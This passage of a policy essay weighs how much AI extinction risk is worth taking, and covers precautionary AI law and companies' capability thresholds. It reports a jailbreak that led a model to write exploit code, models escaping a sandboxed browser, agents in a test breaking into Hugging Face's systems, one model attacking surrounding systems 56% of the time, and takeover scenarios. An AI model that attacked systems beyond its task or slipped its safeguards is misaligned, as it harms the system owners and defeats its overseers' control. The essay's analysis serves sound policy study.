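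The odds are the same in both worlds, so the difference comes entirely from how much people lose when a bet fails. The argument therefore does not count against ordinary technologies. By the same reasoning, societies may stake too little on them, as Alexander complains about nuclear power. But the even chance is far worse than most estimates for AI. With a 5% risk each time, a world that tried ten such technologies would have a 60% chance of surviving. Kelly's formula also concerns repeated bets. If people build superintelligence only once, and it then protects them from later dangers, the long-run growth rate is a poor guide to whether they should build it.

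The formula never permits staking everything unless winning is certain, so taken literally it would forbid even the plough. Alexander avoids this by allowing for the minuscule risk that he thinks every technology carries, but he doesn't say how large a risk is too large.

A company can also take a smaller risk with AI by building a slightly stronger model, keeping it away from important systems and watching what happens. This works if AI fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, as Barnett and colleagues expect, but not if a model behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

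Perhaps the most serious objection is that refusing to build AI is also a bet. A gambler can stay at home with his $1,000, but humanity faces the risks of nuclear war and engineered pathogens even if it doesn't build AI. Suppose these carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them but has a 5% chance of causing extinction itself. The risk over a century without superintelligence is about 9.5%, so building it now would be safer than going without it for a century. But if ten years of research would reduce the risk from AI to 2%, waiting would be safer still, with a total risk of about 3%.

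In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighs these two risks in a similar way. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so sharing safety techniques might encourage some of them to deploy AGI sooner.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

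Economists have tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking, instead of ruling out every bet that could lose everything. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer each year it is used, about five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% risk therefore costs each person the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. At a 2% risk, the cost rises to 12%, so people should shut the AI down immediately.

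As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer people value safety more, so at some point they should stop using the AI even if the risk is only 1% a year. When they should stop depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer, which economists call risk aversion. If doubling their income halves the value of an extra dollar, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer with a 33% risk of extinction. If doubling their income cuts that value to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

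In Jones's second model, all the danger comes at the moment people switch the AI on. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| An extra dollar loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly in proportion to income | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| With the square of income | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
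| With the cube of income | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the two lower rows, doubling lifespans matters far more than making people infinitely rich, because money can improve a year of life only so much, while a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk, 5%, is almost exactly the cut-off for 10% growth in the middle row. Someone who uses that row and expects AI only to make people richer should be nearly undecided. Someone who also expects it to double lifespans should accept a risk almost six times as high.

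A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that Jones leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so overvalues dangerous options. The objection is partly right. When Jones gives much more weight to the future, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as that weight increases further. But if AI also doubles lifespans, this cut-off rises above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. Jones also admits that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people consider the second much worse, and they should want lower cut-offs.

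Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's work to allow for economic growth without advanced AI and for a pause to work on safety. He finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people then give up less by refusing AI.

Jones's method would not have stopped ordinary inventions. Under the assumptions of the middle row, an invention that made everyone permanently 1% richer would be worth an extinction risk of up to about 0.08%. Nobody had reason to think that printing or the steam engine was anywhere near that dangerous. The method can therefore rule out a dangerous AI without ruling out technology in general. Unlike a rule against any chance of ruin, it would also allow AI if the risk were low enough.

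Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use similar methods but focus on AI that takes over society's important decisions. In their model, a takeover ends in disaster if the AI has the wrong goals from the start, or if it has the right goals and later loses them. If each of these has a 10% chance, the total risk after a takeover is 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). They find that a planner who wanted the best for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be reduced to zero. This changes only if extra consumption can keep improving people's lives without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

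Their main comparison leaves out other causes of extinction, which makes refusing AI look safer than it is. They think adding a small, constant risk from other sources would not change the results much. But the comparison would change if AI could remove a large risk.

Ordinary technologies such as the steam engine pose no danger of a takeover, because they can't take charge of the economy. Growiec and Prettner also include dangers that any growing economy can create, such as pollution and new weapons. As long as people are in charge, they can respond to these dangers by spending more on safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner also suppose. After a takeover, people would depend on the AI to notice and respond to them.

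### Adopting a technology slowly in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some industries won't be able to go back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, so more industries should adopt the technology.

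In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best plan is to spread it to every industry over about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

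Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more promising technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement also makes it worse to be stuck with it. And if the technology will bring great benefits for centuries, waiting a few years for them makes little difference to the total.

Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they don't bear all the damage. For instance, a social media company might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, or keeping it out of the most sensitive industries until it has a better record. Legal uncertainty can also do harm. Gans (2024) cites research showing that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

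In this model, slow adoption is the right policy only if some industries could not go back to the old technology and the damage was at least as large as what the new one produced. If every industry could go back, people should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better, and abandon it if it proved harmful. If the damage was smaller than what the technology produced, a more promising technology should spread faster, and every industry should adopt it eventually. Most ordinary inventions can be abandoned or do less damage than that. Leaded petrol was arguably an exception, since it took decades to remove and the harm lead had already done to children's brains could not be undone.

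An important weakness of the model as a guide to AI is its assumption that people learn about the danger just as quickly however few industries use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows the learning, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest early experiments in a few industries as a subject for later work. The model also assumes that the economy can be rebuilt after a disaster. Justifying a risk of extinction would require a longer wait, and waiting would not help if a dangerous AI gave no sign of trouble until it was too late.

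### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026) therefore argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence is not like playing Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might be fatal, but who will die of the disease without it.

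In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If building superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

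This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research is reducing the risk. During each year of waiting, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else, so waiting is worthwhile only if research reduces the risk from AI by roughly as much. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, the best choice is to launch at once, even at a risk of 95%. If people value later years less than earlier ones, longer waits become worthwhile, and it can be best never to launch if the risk is high and stays high.

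These results depend on counting only people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would not count ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry, because the species survives them. If the only other danger is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and the risk from AI again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom leaves this perspective for future work. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct.

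Even existing people have different interests. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait for a safer system. If medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, though such an advance could change his conclusions a great deal.

He advises quickly developing the ability to build superintelligence, then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so a pause of months or a few years would achieve most then. This is plausible if they can keep the system contained, but dangerous if it could escape while they study it or if competitors would not let its makers pause.

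How long the pause should last depends on how productive the research is. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger about every three months. To keep the risk from the strongest model below roughly 1% a month, it would need at least 17 months of such work. If the research were half as productive, the company would need about twice as long.

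A badly designed pause could also make the danger worse. Bostrom warns that it might come too early, exempt the military or drive research into secret programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, and people would lose the benefits.

Bostrom's calculation would permit ordinary technologies, since they carry almost no risk of extinction. But it would also permit some that most people would want to stop. Suppose a new drug would add one year to everyone's life, but only if the whole world took it at once, with some chance that it would kill everybody. By the reasoning in his simplest model, people with 40 years left should accept any risk below 2.4%. A single patient might reasonably take that chance, but hardly anyone would want a government to take it for all of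 humanity, because nobody would be left if the drug proved lethal.

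## Precaution in AI law and company safety rules

Governments and AI companies already have rules for dangers that nobody can measure. Most of these rules are somewhat precautionary, but far less so than a ban on superintelligence or the strict rule that the generality objection refutes. How precautionary a rule is depends on what triggers it, who bears the burden of proof, what it restricts and when anyone has to review it.

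### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts most AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Chatbot makers must let people know they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no new requirements for most other AI, such as spam filters.

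The bans involve little precaution, because nobody is uncertain about what social scoring does, and European lawmakers objected to it. The high-risk rules are more precautionary. Before selling a hiring system, a company must assess the system's risks, document how it works and make sure that a person can oversee it and switch it off. The company bears the burden of proof, but it only has to prove that it took these steps, not that the system is harmless.

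The most precautionary duties concern general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and AI agents. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. However, developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can demand further safeguards if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, so it bears part of the burden of proof for stronger measures.

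The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control, so Druzin and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they complain that the Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. An official code of practice from July 2025 also lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. But developers may comply with the Act without following it, and Meta refused to sign the code because it thought the code went beyond the Act. The Act also exempts military AI and mostly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company used only in its own laboratories.

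The Act therefore easily meets the Rio Declaration's weak version of precaution, but it does not make anyone prove that AI is safe. Many companies still found it too strict, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. It suggested final deadlines of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The proposal would delay protection against familiar harms, such as unfair hiring, but not the duties for the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025 and come closest to addressing the fear of catastrophe.

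### A claimed duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to do more. They think the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, which binds states even without a treaty, and that it has grown beyond environmental law to cover any threat to humanity's existence. They add that the right to life in human rights treaties obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On this argument, a state that did nothing about the risk of extinction from AI would be breaking the law, even if scientists disagreed about the size of the risk.

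Each step is open to dispute. When the European Union relied on precaution to keep out hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined in 1998 to decide whether the principle had become general international law. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, but did not say it already was. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope.

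The United Nations committee that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights expects states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The argument from the right to life therefore depends on evidence that AI could foreseeably cause extinction, and people who doubt that AI could take control will dispute that evidence. China, one of the two leading AI powers, has also never ratified the treaty.

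States have not behaved as if they had such a duty. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. Druzin and colleagues note that the treaty does not specifically address existential risk, a gap they think existing law should fill. A sceptic could reply that governments negotiating a treaty on AI would probably have mentioned a duty to prevent extinction if they thought they had one.

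Even if the duty exists, it leaves open which measures a state must take. A government could argue that it complies by testing models. One considering a ban could point out that patients waiting for new medicines also have a right to life.

### Permissionless innovation

An influential school of American policy starts from the opposite presumption. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most other problems as they arise, and that basing policy on the worst case prevents the best outcomes from ever happening. His main example is the internet, where American lawmakers in the 1990s let companies launch services without asking permission and protected them from most lawsuits over what their users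 posted.

He makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A 5% risk of extinction would not qualify, because the harm is not highly probable. Leaded petrol would not have qualified either, because it poisoned people slowly. The exception would be more reasonable if it required less probability for more severe harms, as weighing a precaution's cost against its expected benefit does.

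The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar case about AI in 2019. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue against strong precaution because they expect it to slow the development and use of AI. They would replace it with an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary.

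The innovation principle is a sensible default for a translation app or a warehouse robot, which people can stop using if it does harm. But people who fear superintelligence think its worst harms would be irreversible. The principle assumes they are wrong, so it can't be used to refute them.

### The American measures of 2026

The Trump administration also began by opposing most regulation of AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted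 partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14.

As written, this is very weak precaution. Developers take part voluntarily and don't have to prove anything. The order also says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a law and national security website, the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully, and the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to do so without it.

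Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used an existing power to apply export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

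The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) mentions a wider worry that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced AI. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

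This was close to strong precaution in practice. The government stopped people from using a product because of a suspected danger, and let them use it again after its maker responded. But the controls would have failed some of the conditions that the European Commission set for precautionary measures in 2000. One condition is that similar risks be treated consistently. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, yet the controls covered only two models, both Anthropic's. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though it also reports that government researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the change. Another condition is proportionality, and a rule against foreign users that cuts off all users is hard to call proportionate. The controls came closer to meeting the condition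 that measures be reviewed, since they lasted only 18 days.

Some critics doubt that the government was acting out of caution. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened of the model and wanted to hurt Anthropic, with which they had been feuding over military uses of Claude. If so, the episode is evidence of how officials can abuse a power to stop releases, and we can learn little from it about precaution.

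The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested on 16 June that the ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this should not "become the long-term default", and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

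Think tanks on the right and the left concluded that the voluntary framework was in practice a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) added that officials had reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework did not specify how large a national risk had to be or which models counted as state of the art. Without those details, a company can't know what it has to prove to meet a burden of proof.

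The free-market James Madison Institute also warns that if companies can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions in return. These might be reasonable at first but later include limits on what the model may say. Anthropic drew a different lesson, and EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A published standard would let a court check whether officials had followed it, though the danger of political pressure would remain.

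### Company thresholds and the "cannot rule out" standard

AI companies' own rules are more explicit about precaution. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary for a model. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. Anthropic (2026), which announces the third version of its policy, describes the original commitments as if-then rules. For example, if a model can help people make biological weapons, then the company must protect it against misuse and theft. A model clearly below every threshold needs no extra safeguards, so the policy doesn't treat all AI as dangerous.

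The difficult cases are models that might have crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first released model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 had this ability. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor in related tests, and some outside testers said it was unlike anything they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had the ability, so it applied the protections "as a precautionary measure".

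This standard reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a company has tested ten models, and each still has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the company adds extra protection only after proof of danger, it will release all ten without it, including about two dangerous ones. If it must add protection unless it can rule out danger, it will protect all ten, about eight of them needlessly. The second policy is better if leaving a dangerous model unprotected does more than four times as much harm as protecting a safe one.

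Anthropic kept the harm from unnecessary protections fairly low. Its new classifiers initially blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, was not close enough to the threshold to need the protections. Anthropic also said it might remove them from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

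But further tests did not settle the question. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies end. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". It kept its own safeguards in place, but found that the uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. A temporary precaution can therefore last indefinitely, as critics of the precautionary principle would expect. This matters little for an inexpensive filter on a few dangerous subjects, but it would matter a great deal for a ban on a whole technology.

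OpenAI applied the same standard to hacking. Under its rules, a model is rated "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and set up automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent.

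These precautions took more time and computing power than a filter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

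This time the uncertainty lasted less than a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In one test, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have worked on the model for more than three weeks without the stricter controls. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It now judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra, with more limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

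The two-week pause, however, was a response to an incident rather than a precaution. AI agents in an earlier OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from the same test to see whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging if it did not recognise the test.

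In both cases the developer wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof and also judges whether it has met it. California, New York and the European Union have started to require the leading developers to publish such policies, which lets outsiders see the thresholds but doesn't ensure that they are strict enough.

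Companies can also change their rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are close to strong precaution. For example, when companies rely heavily on an AI that might be capable of sabotage, its developer should make "a strong argument" that the AI will not use sabotage to permanently raise the odds of a global catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to follow all of these recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

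Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. An earlier critic, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, complained that the company had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A defender replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it prefers honesty about these limits to promises that a company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

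Anthropic claims that a precaution could itself increase the danger, which resembles the paralysis objection. The claim could be true of a long pause by one company. But every developer can say the same about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". A rule that binds all the leading developers would remove this excuse, which is one reason some people want governments to act together.

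### Calls for prohibition

The strictest proposals would stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The signatories included Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so.

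The first condition is a form of strong precaution, close to the one MIRI proposes. The second is different, because the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. Many Europeans, for example, still distrust genetically modified food despite reassuring scientific reviews. Supporters can reply that experts' approval isn't enough for a technology that could change or end everyone's life. This argument is about consent and would apply even if nobody feared a catastrophe.

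The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. He denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. That is fair if adequate measures are possible, but if they are not, the requirement amounts to a permanent ban.

A ban also needs a way to recognise an attempt to build superintelligence. The zone of ambiguity that Anthropic found in biology would probably be wider for superintelligence, because it covers almost every mental task. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate junior AI researchers' work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a ban would therefore take effect well before superintelligence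 and would also stop some systems that would never have become superintelligent. If the ban required proof instead, it might take effect too late.

Some developers also want collective restraint. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published a post calling for a global pause in AI development and warning about models improving themselves. A shared pause would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but companies would still need a way to check that their competitors had stopped.

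In September 2025, as the United Nations General Assembly opened its annual session, more than 200 public figures called for "red lines", things that no AI should do or that nobody should use AI to do. They asked governments to agree on these by the end of 2026. Their examples included mass surveillance, which is dangerous even without superintelligence, and AI that copies itself without permission. The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly discussion among governments. These can help states learn about the risks but cannot restrict companies.

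The British government also proposed international principles on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but would not prohibit any particular system. It would amount to a ban on superintelligence if people had to be certain of keeping control, but would be much closer to the AI Act if reasonable safeguards were enough.

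### How far the rules reach

The generality objection is about rules that would restrict all technology. The table compares the main rules and proposals by what triggers them, who must produce evidence and which systems they cover.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Burden of proof | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | The use, such as hiring | The company, to show a careful process | Much ordinary software |
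| AI Act, most capable models | Computing power used in training | The developer, to show that it manages the risks | The largest general-purpose models |
| American voluntary framework | Hacking ability in a classified test | Nobody, officially | Models above the NSA's threshold |
| Export controls of June 2026 | A reported way round the safeguards | Anthropic, in practice | Two models |
| Company thresholds | A danger that the company can't rule out | The company, which also judges the evidence | Its own most capable models |
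| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Whoever wants to build it | Superintelligence, if people can identify it |

None of these rules requires the inventor of a new battery or vaccine to prove anything about AI catastrophe. The AI Act's high-risk tier has the widest reach of the rules in the table, and it applies to a small company that sells software for ranking job applications. Lawmakers wrote that tier mainly to prevent discrimination and unsafe products, so critics who think it burdens ordinary innovation are objecting more to consumer protection than to fear of extinction.

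Druzin and colleagues' argument could apply much more widely than any rule in the table. If states must act against every existential threat with a nonzero probability, they must also act against engineered pathogens, mirror life and any later invention that someone can connect to extinction. The duty could still be mild, but there would be no limit on the technologies it covered unless it also required a minimum probability.

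The American export controls covered only two models, but the government imposed them under a power it has long used for other technologies with military uses, including computer chips and machine tools. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies gave foreign customers web browsers with weaker protection. It relaxed most of those limits in 2000, after years of complaints from industry and privacy campaigners. Congress could have written a narrower law for dangerous AI models, with a published threshold and a right of appeal, but it had not, so officials who wanted to stop a release used the broader power.
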